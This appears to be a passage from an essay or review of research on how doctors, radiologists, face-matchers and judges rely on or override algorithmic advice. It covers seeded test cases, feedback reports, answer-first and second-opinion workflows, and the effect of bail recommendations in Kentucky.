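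A hospital could copy this by inserting old cases with known answers into a doctor's queue and attaching wrong advice to some of them. The software would reveal each test as soon as the doctor decided, and cancel any order before it reached a pharmacy. If a doctor saw 50 recommendations a day and 3% of them were tests, completing 100 tests would take about 67 working days. If only half of the tests contained wrong advice, measuring how often the doctor follows wrong advice with the same precision would take twice as long, assuming that medical cases vary about as much as bags do.

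The other half should contain correct advice. If every seeded recommendation were wrong, a doctor could get a perfect score by rejecting all advice. Similarly, airport screeners are usually scored on the share of fictional threats they detect, so one who flagged every bag would score 100%. Buser and colleagues note that systems that insert pictures of whole bags can also insert harmless ones and count false alarms.

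Seeded cases might improve performance as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied the tendency to miss things that rarely appear. Students searched for a letter among similar shapes, and the letter was present in only 10% of ordinary trials. Adding trials that contained the letter made students more likely to find it in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms. In a later experiment with two target letters, detection of the letter that appeared often in the added trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not a significant change.

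Most of the benefit came from the extra trials themselves, which also helped students who received no feedback on them, apparently because the letter no longer seemed so rare. If this applies to algorithmic advice, seeded errors would mostly help people catch similar errors, so seeding only wrong drug doses in a hospital probably wouldn't help doctors notice more wrong diagnoses. However, these students had no AI advice to follow, and false alarms were so rare in this easy task that the results provide little evidence about whether seeding would make people reject good advice.

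### Training that shows how a tool fails

Users can also see a tool's mistakes before they start work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows the danger of giving users only correct advice at first. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

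The experiment had no group that saw failures first, so it can't show how much of this was due to the perfect start. But users can get a misleading start without being deceived. A tool that is right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of getting its first ten cases right, which means many users would begin with a perfect run.

In failure-exposure training, users would decide past cases with the tool's advice and learn the correct answer after each one. The cases would include examples of each known type of failure. Because failures have to be more common in the training than in daily work, the trainer should also tell users the tool's real error rate. It would also help to pair each failure with a similar case that the tool got right, because a radiologist who sees only the tool's misses at the edge of an image may start to distrust all its advice there.

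Recent trials with doctors don't test this kind of training directly. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, all 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The half given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while the half given deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points, or about 28 points on each flawed case if the whole loss came from those three.

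There was clearly still a lot of over-reliance after the course. The course may have reduced it, but we can't tell without a comparison group of untrained doctors. Another 2025 trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limit because all 60 participants had training in AI. A test of the training itself would have to assign it at random and count both kinds of error.

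The second count matters because people can learn to resist bad advice without learning to accept good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Cadets abandoned their own answers for wrong advice from an AI at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public. But cadets were not similarly more likely to accept correct advice. The academy selects its students, so training may not explain the difference between the groups.

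### Performance feedback for radiologists

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, gave eight radiologists a report on their own decisions. In the first round, each radiologist examined 75 prostate MRI scans for cancer, making a diagnosis, seeing the AI's answer and then making a final decision. At least 30 days later, they received the report on their results, answered a question to show they had read it, and examined 100 scans, 50 of them from the first round.

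The report gave each radiologist's accuracy with and without the AI, and the accuracy of the AI alone. On the 50 shared scans, the AI alone was 70.0% accurate. The radiologists were 62.5% accurate by themselves and 65.7% accurate with the AI in the first round. After the report they were 64.7% accurate, which was not a significant change.

The study's detailed counts make it possible to work out both error rates across all the scans.

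| | First round | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers that radiologists followed | 120 of 184 (65%) | 131 of 192 (68%) |
| Right AI answers that radiologists overrode | 83 of 416 (20%) | 112 of 608 (18%) |

Radiologists followed slightly more of the AI's answers, both good and bad, and there is no sign that they got better at distinguishing the two. The comparison between rounds is imprecise because half of the scans in the second round were new.

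Even these small changes can't be credited to the report, because Chen and colleagues changed the workflow at the same time. In the second round, radiologists saw the AI's answer before recording their own diagnosis. That alone could have led them to follow the AI more. It could also have hidden a benefit, if the report made them more discerning and the new order made them less so. The study had no comparison group, and eight people are too few to detect a modest effect. A better test would keep the workflow the same and give the report to a random half of the radiologists.

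The report may also have omitted the most useful number, which is how often radiologists stuck with a wrong diagnosis when the AI's advice was correct. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the report told radiologists how many of their switches to the AI's answer had been right and how many had been mistakes, but they mention no separate count of the times radiologists wrongly refused to switch. The average radiologist had made between three and four good switches and one bad one, but had stuck with a wrong diagnosis against correct advice about ten times. Radiologists could have inferred the problem from the AI's higher accuracy, but a list of ten cancers and false alarms that the AI got right would have been more vivid.

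### Whether seeing errors drives people away

The main objection to all of these remedies is that they show people an algorithm's mistakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* summarises an earlier finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when they have seen that it errs less than humans do. People were less tolerant of the algorithm's small mistakes than of humans' larger ones. If feedback on mistakes made by following advice has the same effect, staff could abandon a tool that outperforms them.

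Counting mistaken overrides as well should help, since it shows people what they lose by rejecting the tool. But the earlier finding is a reason to doubt that this is enough, because those people avoided the algorithm even after seeing evidence that it was more accurate. The prostate radiologists also knew how the AI's record compared with their own, yet their average trust in it fell from 3 out of 5 after the first round to 2.5 in the survey after the second. With eight people, the drop may be chance, but it hardly suggests that an honest comparison restores confidence.

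Giving people control over the final answer may do more to keep them willing to use an algorithm after it errs. Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a maths test, after telling them that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When they had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, 76% chose it, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. In a later experiment, people who could adjust the model's predictions did not lose confidence in it after it erred, and they were more willing to keep using it after feedback.

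The all-or-nothing version of the objection probably overstates the risk for professionals who can override a recommendation, because they can reject one answer without giving up the tool. But they may not use this control well. The prostate radiologists could reject any answer, and in the first round they kept their own diagnosis in 80% of the cases where the AI disagreed. They were right in only 44% of the cases where they kept it.

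### Professionals who already give AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, partly because real patients get follow-up tests only if somebody already suspects a problem. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved their assessments closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average.

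To find out why, the researchers compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly. The calculation uses odds, the chance that disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 0.25, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 8. The correct new odds are 2, or a 67% chance. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, where full weight is 1. The weights are exponents, so the radiologist's new odds are 0.25^0.88 × 8^0.26, or about 0.51. That is a 34% chance, about half of what the evidence justifies.

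Feedback that focused on the AI's failures could lower that weight further. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not fully solve the problem either, because they also treated its estimate as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow misleads both the radiologist and the AI, giving the AI's agreement more weight would make the radiologist more confident in a mistake. Extra pay for accuracy did not significantly change the results, which suggests that lack of effort was not the problem.

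Individual results also differ widely from the average. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, so a department-wide message to trust it more or less would be wrong for many of them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. This is a correlation, but it is a reason to test giving radiologists personal reports.

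Those reports could separate cases by how confident the AI was. Its help improved assessments when it was confident that disease was absent, and made them worse when it was unsure. A radiologist who learned that most of their mistaken overrides involved confident estimates, and that most of their mistakes from following the AI involved uncertain ones, would know when to rely on it more and when to rely on it less.

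## Using the algorithm as a second opinion

A personal report reaches people after they have finished the case. An organisation can also try to change how people weigh an algorithm's advice during the case, by treating the algorithm as a second opinion. This can mean three things. A hospital may call its software a second opinion and change nothing else. It may use a second-opinion workflow, in which doctors record a diagnosis before they see the software's. Or it may bring in another person, whose view the doctor can weigh against the software's.

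Calling an algorithm a "second opinion" could make people feel more or less free to override it. A manager might choose the name to stress that the software only advises. But in medicine a second opinion usually comes from another doctor, and Kempt and Nagel (2021) argue in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* that a doctor may not dismiss one without justification, because both doctors are experts of equal standing. A nurse who hears the sepsis alert called a "second opinion" might therefore feel more obliged to explain ignoring it.

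### Revising a view instead of overruling a tool

Recording a judgment first changes what it means to disagree with the software. A radiologist who sees the software's verdict of "fracture" and then decides that there isn't one has overruled a tool. But if the radiologist has already entered "no fracture" when the verdict appears, overriding it takes no further work, while following it requires changing the recorded answer.

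This reduces the burden of overriding, but it can add one to following. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that people feel more regret after reversing a decision, even when reversals improve the results. In the earlier example, each mistake carried a loss of 10, and an extra penalty of 5 for a mistaken override put the override threshold at 0.6. If that penalty disappears and giving up a correct first answer carries an extra 5 instead, the threshold falls to 10/25, or 0.4. A radiologist who thought the software had a 55% chance of being right would then still stick with their own answer of "no fracture".

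Blame from other people may not shift in the same way. The file now shows the doctor's first answer, the software's contrary advice and the doctor's decision to ignore it, which could look bad in court if the doctor was wrong. If that prospect restores the extra penalty of 5 for a mistaken override while the regret remains, the two penalties cancel out and the threshold returns to 0.5.

Kempt and Nagel think that a disagreement with a machine is harder to settle than one with a colleague. Two doctors can exchange reasons, but many diagnostic systems can't explain how they reached a result. The doctor must either accept a diagnosis they can't confirm or reject it without being able to say exactly why. If the second opinion confirms the doctor's diagnosis, Kempt and Nagel think the doctor has nothing further to justify. Jongsma and Sand reply in *Agree to disagree* that the burden of proof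 should be the same for agreement and disagreement. A practical reason to side with them is that a rule that examines only disagreements, like the prompts in Liu and Wu's experiment, misses any mistake that the person and the algorithm share.

The workflow also depends on people forming their own answer before they see the algorithm's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), the same two philosophers warn that doctors may look at the machine's diagnosis first and then construct their own to fit it. One of their remedies is software that reacts only to a diagnosis the doctor has already made. A doctor in a hurry could still enter any plausible diagnosis just to see the machine's.

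### Radiologists who answered first

Deciding first was one of the three forcing designs in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, but its participants were not experts. Fogliato and colleagues tested deciding first on 19 veterinary radiologists who worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts together with the image. The other eight answered first, then saw the verdicts and could revise their answers.

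Radiologists who answered first agreed less often with the AI, whether or not it was right. When it flagged a finding as present, they recorded the finding 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the group that saw the verdicts immediately. The error rates are most reliable for findings that radiologists seldom dispute. On those, the answer-first group followed 34% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 38% for the other group, and rejected 6% of its correct verdicts, compared with 4%. Both differences are imprecise because there were so few radiologists.

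At those rates, answering first improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 67% of the time. This AI was correct on 94% of all findings, so the extra mistaken overrides should have outnumbered the compliance errors avoided. Overall accuracy was slightly lower in the answer-first group (90% versus 91%), but the study was too small to detect such a difference.

The answer-first group revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that the AI contradicted. They found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. The form they filled in may partly explain this, because every answer was set to "no" at the start. An untouched "no" could be a considered judgment or a box that the radiologist had skipped, and changing it meant going back through a list of 33 findings that they thought they had finished.

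A more recent comparison found that compliance errors were about as common when radiologists saw the AI's rating before their own reading as when they saw it afterward. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category on the suspicion scale. Radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered ratings when they saw the AI first (65 of 180) and 33.9% when they saw it second (61 of 180). The article does not report how often they rejected sound ratings in each order.

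The change was much larger, to 17.8% and 17.2%, when the radiologists saw heatmaps of the areas that influenced the AI. However, the heatmap session came last, after they had read the same mammograms twice, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

These radiologists gave up correct first ratings about a third of the time, while the veterinary radiologists almost never revised anything. This may be because moving a rating by one category is a smaller concession than changing "absent" to "present", which means admitting a mistake. If so, people in a second-opinion workflow will cling to their first answers most when they have to answer yes or no.

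### Advice on request, or only after a disagreement

Software can also show its advice only when the user asks for it, or only when its answer differs from the user's. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested both designs in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. People living in Germany decided whether two photographs showed the same man, much as an officer does at passport control. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

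In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They did so for only 26.5% of those pairs. When the AI was right, having to ask lowered the odds of a correct answer by 13%, which was just statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, having to ask raised the odds by about 40%, but there were too few such cases for this to be significant. People who asked were especially likely to follow the advice, probably because they asked when they had no firm view.

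The second experiment showed 77 people the AI's verdict every time and let them ask for a score of how similar the faces were. They asked in 12.0% of the cases where the AI was right and 19.9% of the cases where it was wrong, so their doubts were a weak sign of real errors. About 88% of the requests were still for cases where the AI was right, because it was right so often. After asking for the score, people agreed with the AI less often and made more mistakes when its verdict was right.

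The third experiment comes closest to a second-opinion workflow. For some pairs, 86 people saw the software's verdict immediately. For others, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it disagreed with their answer. The errors per 1,000 pairs were as follows.

| Error | Verdict shown immediately | Answer first, verdict shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict rejected | 55.8 | 40.1 |
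| Wrong verdict accepted after seeing it | 21.2 | 9.0 |
| Same mistake as the AI, no verdict shown | – | 19.2 |
| Total | 77.0 | 68.3 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance, but that people then also disregard more correct advice. People in the third experiment reacted to objections in this way, keeping their own answer in 84% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong, but also in 41% of those where it was right.

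Counting every pair gives the opposite result. People who answered first ended up with the AI's wrong answer 38% of the time, compared with 28% for people who saw the verdict immediately. They ended up rejecting its right answer 4.3% of the time, compared with 6.0%. The total number of errors did not differ significantly. The increase in wrong answers shared with the AI came from pairs where the person and the AI made the same mistake. The software showed nothing for those pairs, so the person had no reason to look again.

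The experiment also had little over-reliance to remove, so a workflow that protects people from the algorithm's influence could do little good. People's first answers, given without advice, were wrong for 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI's wrong verdict from the start raised that to only 28%.

People who changed a wrong answer after correct advice were no more confident in the result than people who made mistakes. Those who rejected wrong advice were more confident than either group. This suggests that people feel less secure revising an answer than keeping it, even when revising is right. Kokje and colleagues did not measure how responsible people felt, which can differ from confidence, since a doctor can feel fully responsible for a decision they seriously doubt.

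Software could make it easier for people to revise their answers by giving them a better reason to do so. Once someone has recorded an answer, the software can provide a contrastive explanation, which shows why it chose its own answer over theirs. For example, a traveller's photograph might match the passport in the hairline but not in the shape of the ear, and an officer could check that detail. But a specific objection would also be more persuasive when it was wrong.

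### A measure of appropriate reliance

Recording people's first answers lets researchers see who changed their mind and whether they should have. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) use this to measure how doctors rely on AI. They combined six studies of more than 300 medical professionals, who interpreted material such as knee scans, heart tracings and videos of the bowel. Each gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision.

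The researchers sort each case by whether the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. The table applies their method to 100 imaginary cases with an 80% accurate AI, using numbers chosen to resemble their pooled results. It omits two patterns, both probably rare, in which someone changes their first answer even though the AI agreed with it.

| First answer | AI | Final answer | Cases (illustration) | Counts as appropriate reliance |
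|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 63 | Only if confidence rose |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Only if confidence fell |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 6 | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 11 | No |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | No |

The score is the share of all cases that count. Here 14 cases count automatically, and another 73 count only if confidence moved the right way. If it did in 14 of those 73, the score would be 28%, the pooled figure that Cabitza and colleagues report and class as "poor".

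That label is easy to misread because the score depends on how the doctors' confidence changed. In these 100 cases, the doctors followed right advice or overrode wrong advice 77 times, which is 77% appropriate reliance by the usual definition. On this measure, the same 77 correct decisions could score anywhere from 14% to 87%, depending only on changes in confidence. A doctor who is right and already completely confident can't become more confident when the AI agrees, so the case counts against them. A doctor who makes the same mistake as the AI but becomes less sure of it counts as a success, although the patient still gets the wrong diagnosis.

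When the AI contradicted a first diagnosis, doctors kept their own 72% of the time. If their diagnosis was wrong and the advice was correct, they kept the diagnosis nearly twice as often as they corrected it. They seldom gave up a right diagnosis for wrong advice. The radiologists in Chen and colleagues' prostate study behaved similarly when they answered before seeing the AI's advice. Accuracy still rose after doctors saw the AI, by 2 points according to the paper's summary and 3.5 according to its results.

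Doctors deferred to the AI in 13% of disagreements over knee scans and 44% of those over spinal X-rays. The six studies show that doctors who answer first tend to keep their answers when the AI disagrees. None of the studies had a group that saw the AI's diagnosis first, so they can't show how much of this is due to answering first.

### Adding a peer's opinion

A doctor who is unsure whether to believe the software can ask a colleague. Answering before seeing the AI's verdict reduces exposure to its influence, but may also make doctors less likely to consult someone. When the veterinary radiologists recorded a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, those who had seen its verdicts from the start said they would consult a colleague 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had answered first. For findings that needed immediate care, the rates were 22% and 9%.

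Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested the effect of another opinion in three experiments. Workers recruited online judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI that judged 15 of them correctly. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw the opinion of another worker, who had judged the review without the AI. The researchers chose these other workers so that some agreed with the AI about 77% of the time, some about half the time and some 30% of the time.

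Even the peers who mostly agreed with the AI made participants less willing to follow it. Acceptance of wrong advice fell by about 12 percentage points, and rejection of right advice rose by about 6. With this AI, that means participants followed wrong advice roughly 3 fewer times per 100 reviews and overrode right advice 4 to 5 more times. The two changes would cancel out if the AI were about 66% accurate. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. The peers who disagreed most with the AI produced larger shifts in both directions.

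People trusted the AI less when a peer disagreed with it, whether or not the peer was right, but they did not trust it more when a peer agreed. This was harmful because many of the objections were wrong. If someone agrees with a 75% accurate AI on only 30% of yes-or-no questions, they can be right at most 55% of the time, even if they spot every one of its mistakes. Participants with such peers often gave up sound advice because someone little more accurate than chance had objected.

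In the second experiment, 516 new participants saw the same kind of extra opinions, but some were told that the opinions came from another worker and others that they came from a different AI. The stated source made no significant difference. Every version increased mistaken overrides, and two of the four reduced overall accuracy. This is evidence that people respond more to what an extra opinion says than to who supposedly gave it. It doesn't show what would happen if a hospital relabeled its main tool, because the first AI's advice had the same description throughout.

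In the third experiment, 336 people could see a peer's opinion only by clicking a button. Only 31 people offered agreeable peers and 44 offered disagreeable ones ever clicked it. Among everyone offered the button, people rejected right advice significantly more often, but the fall in their acceptance of wrong advice was not significant.

The result looks better for the 31 people who used the button with agreeable peers. They accepted 47% of the wrong advice, compared with 61% among similar people in the control group. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, which implies that they rejected correct advice about a fifth of the time, the same as the control group. However, these people chose to use the button, and matching them by age and education can't rule out other differences. The comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and it found more mistaken overrides.

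Those 31 people were also only slightly better than chance at choosing when to ask. They requested an opinion on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. An employer that offers colleagues' opinions on request should therefore not expect staff to know when they need one. The employer could request a second opinion itself when the software's confidence is low, as Lu and colleagues suggest, or show the majority view of several colleagues so that one poor judge has less influence.

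### Letting a second person settle disagreements

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement" for medicine. If the AI confirms the doctor's diagnosis, the doctor needs to do nothing more. If the AI's diagnosis differs too much from the doctor's, a second doctor gives an opinion. The doctor in charge then has a colleague who can offer reasons, which the software often can't.

Berger and colleagues study a stricter version, the hybrid confirmation tree. Suppose a dermatologist looks at a photograph of a mole and records that it is harmless. The AI judges the same photograph separately and calls for a biopsy. Since they disagree, a second dermatologist judges the photograph without AI advice and has the deciding vote. If the AI had also judged the mole harmless, that answer would have stood without a second dermatologist.

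Neither dermatologist sees the algorithm's advice before deciding, so neither has to override it in the usual sense. The procedure may remove much of the responsibility asymmetry. But the first dermatologist can be outvoted on their own patient. If the biopsy causes harm, the first dermatologist will have disagreed with it, and the second may never have met the patient. A hospital would need to say in advance which of them is responsible for the decision.

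This design improves accuracy if, for example, the two dermatologists and the AI are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. In 100 cases, the first dermatologist and the AI are both right in 64 and both wrong in 4, and they disagree in 32. The second dermatologist decides those 32 cases and gets about 26 right, so nearly 90 decisions are correct, compared with 80 for any of the three alone.

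Real gains are smaller, because people and algorithms tend to find the same cases difficult. Berger and colleagues used more than 41,000 human decisions from the ten datasets in their reanalysis to calculate how the tree would have performed. In all ten, the tree was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 overall. These results come from recombining existing records, so they don't show how staff would behave if they knew a colleague might outvote them.

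The improvement came entirely from accepting more right answers. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person accepted the AI's answer 71% of the time if it was right and rejected it 47% of the time if it was wrong. For people who saw the advice, these rates were 34% and 80%, as given earlier. So the tree reduces mistaken overrides but increases compliance errors, while most remedies for over-reliance aim to do the opposite.

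Whether that is a good exchange depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the tree does better than ordinary advice with any AI that is right more than about 53% of the time. If a compliance error does three times as much harm as the other kind, that threshold rises to about 77%, which is the average accuracy of the AIs in these datasets, so the extra staff would bring no benefit.

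This approach takes considerable extra staff time. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset, and the average was about a third. For every 100 cases, roughly 33 extra judgments led to 4 or 5 more correct decisions. That is about seven extra judgments for each mistake avoided. If each judgment takes ten minutes, 100 cases need another five and a half hours of skilled work.

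The second person's skill matters. The weakest third of decision-makers did 17 points better than with AI advice when the second person came from the strongest third, but about 1 point worse when the second person was also from the weakest third. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors make the first judgment and have senior doctors settle the disagreements. The tree is a poor choice where nobody is good at the task. People who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine were right only 51% of the time, against 87% for the AI, so the deciding vote was close to random. In three versions of that task, showing people the AI's answer with an explanation worked better than the tree.

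Like the rule of disagreement, the tree does not catch mistakes that the first person and the algorithm both make, unless the hospital also sends some of the cases where the two agree to the second person, which takes more staff time.

Some decisions also can't wait for another opinion. In the Nevada case, a physician happened to overhear the argument and settled it. To make this kind of review a rule, an emergency department would need a doctor who could come within minutes whenever a nurse disagreed with the software.

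## Showing a prediction without recommending an action

Most second-opinion workflows still tell the user what to do at some point. An organisation could instead have its software show only a prediction, such as a 30% chance that a defendant will miss a court date, and let the user decide what to do. The user would then have no recommendation to override. Whether decisions would improve depends on how the recommendation had been affecting them.

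A recommendation can change a decision without adding any information. Suppose a judge expects a loss of 2 from jailing a defendant before trial, and a loss of 10 from releasing one who then commits a crime. The judge will jail anyone whose chance of offending is above 2/10, or 20%. Now suppose the state officially recommends release, and this halves the judge's blame if the defendant commits a crime. The loss falls from 10 to 5, and the threshold rises to 40%. The judge will now release a defendant with a 30% chance of offending instead of jailing them, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

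### Bail in Kentucky before and after June 2011

Predictions and recommendations are usually introduced together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied an exception in Kentucky, where judges already had predictions when the state added recommendations.

After an arrest, a court officer interviewed the defendant and calculated a risk score from a checklist. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, lists the questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer then described the case to a judge by phone and could mention the risk level but not the score. Within a few minutes, the judge decided whether the defendant had to post money bail to get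 out of jail.

In June 2011 a new law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. The checklist stayed the same. A judge who wanted money bail anyway had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The recommendation to waive money bail covered about 90% of cases, whereas judges had previously waived it in 32%. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points would have matched judges' existing practice. The legislature chose 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail, but the same scores could have supported a much stricter recommendation.

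Lenient decisions rose from 31% to about 46% in low-risk and moderate-risk cases, with no similar rise in high-risk cases. By these figures, judges still overrode the recommendation more than half the time.

Albright also made a closer comparison, between defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Defendants with 13 points are almost the same risk as those with 14, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. After the law, being just below the cut-off raised the chance of a lenient decision by 12.7 percentage points. Some of that gap had other causes, because defendants just below the cut-off were also labeled "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer of them had felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves an effect of 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, on a base of 16%.

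That figure may still be slightly too high. Officers could leave out the risk level before the law but had to mention it afterwards, so some judges were hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated how many from the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides and any gap should come from the label. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of the earlier cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40% in lenient decisions for these marginal cases. (McKay's article, based on an earlier draft, gives 50%.)

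### Whether blame explains the change

Albright compares two predictions to argue that blame affects judges' decisions. If recommendations only inform judges, then judges who already know the risk level should ignore them. If recommendations also reduce the blame for some mistakes, leniency should increase for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and stay the same for high-risk ones, which is what Albright found.

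The most persuasive evidence comes from people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk points. Judges could see without any software that these defendants were low risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright suggests that judges could now share the blame with the legislature if a release went badly. Judges in New York have similarly pointed to the law, telling courtrooms that they were releasing people only because it forced them to.

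But nobody measured how much blame Kentucky's judges expected, and other explanations fit the same pattern. Some judges may have felt they ought to respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have found it slightly easier to agree than to give a reason, even a two-word one. Judges may also have learned something from the recommendation. A "moderate" rating means only that a defendant is riskier than some and safer than others, so a law recommending release could have persuaded judges that the actual danger was small. This explanation is less plausible for a first-time defendant with no risk points.

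The law's other provisions are a less plausible explanation. The law was about 150 pages long and also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, but Albright excluded the offences this affected. To explain the result, any other provision would have had to change decisions below 14 points without changing those above.

The study is therefore strong evidence that recommendations influence judges separately from predictions, and weaker evidence that blame is the reason. Researchers could check whether the effect is larger for judges with an election coming up, as it should be if blame is the reason.

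Kentucky also shows that leaving out the recommendation can favor harsher decisions. Judges who see only a prediction already have a reason to be harsh, since only their lenient mistakes come to light. The recommendation countered that incentive. Albright cites a study by Hausman in which release rates in US immigration detention fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release, although its predictions changed at the same time.

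Albright found that recommending a bail decision made judges more likely to choose it. The results don't cover what defendants did after release, so they can't show how many of the extra releases were mistakes.

### When hiding a prediction can help

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, which gave the override thresholds earlier, software sometimes leads to better decisions by giving no recommendation. The outcome *Y* is good or bad, and the person's action *A* is safe or risky. The person has private information *H*, and the machine has information *M*, which is unrelated to the earlier *M* for the loss from a mistaken override. Playing safe when the outcome would have been good causes a loss of *c*₁, and taking the risk when the outcome is bad causes a loss of *c*₂. Without a recommendation, the person plays safe when the probability of a bad outcome is above *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂).

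A recommendation *R* changes these costs. If the software recommends the safe action, a person who takes the risk and gets a bad outcome feels an extra loss, Δ₂. The threshold for playing safe then drops to *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ₂). A person who plays safe when the software recommends the risky action, and turns out to be wrong, feels a similar loss, Δ₁. McLaughlin and Spiess call such preferences recommendation-dependent.

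In one example, *H* and *M* are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability of a bad outcome is their average, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both 1, so the best rule is to take the risk whenever the average is 50% or less. The software shows the probability based only on its own information, *M*. This score is (1 + 2*M*)/4, which ranges from 25% to 75%. A person who sees the score can work out *M* and combine it with *H*, but they also treat any score above 50% as advice to play safe.

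Let Δ₁ be zero and Δ₂ be 0.5, the same proportion as the penalty of 5 on a loss of 10 in the earlier examples. Suppose *M* is 0.55 and *H* is 0.40. The software shows 52.5%, while the true probability is 47.5%, so taking the risk is correct. The person plays safe anyway, because they take the risk against a safe recommendation only when the probability is 40% or below.

Now suppose the software hides scores close to 50%. The person knows that hidden scores average 50%, so they treat *M* as 0.5 and estimate the probability at 45%. With no advice to go against, they correctly take the risk, so hiding the score improves their decision.

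Hiding the score can also lead to a worse decision. If *M* is 0.45 and *H* is 0.52, the true probability is 48.5%, and someone who saw the score would rightly take the risk. With the score hidden, they would estimate 51% and choose the safe action. This mistake does little harm because the two actions are almost equally good, as they generally are when the score is near the middle.

The table gives the expected number of mistakes per 100 cases when the software hides every score between 43% and 57%, about 28% of all scores.

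| Display (calculated from the example) | No extra loss (Δ₂ = 0) | Δ₂ = 0.5 | Δ₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Every score shown | 33.3 | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| Middle scores hidden | 33.4 | 33.9 | 34.2 |

Hiding scores does slight harm if people don't feel the extra loss. Hiding them prevents about one mistake in 500 cases if the extra loss is half as large as the loss from an ordinary mistake, and about six if it is twice as large. These gains are small, given that the design hides more than a quarter of the predictions.

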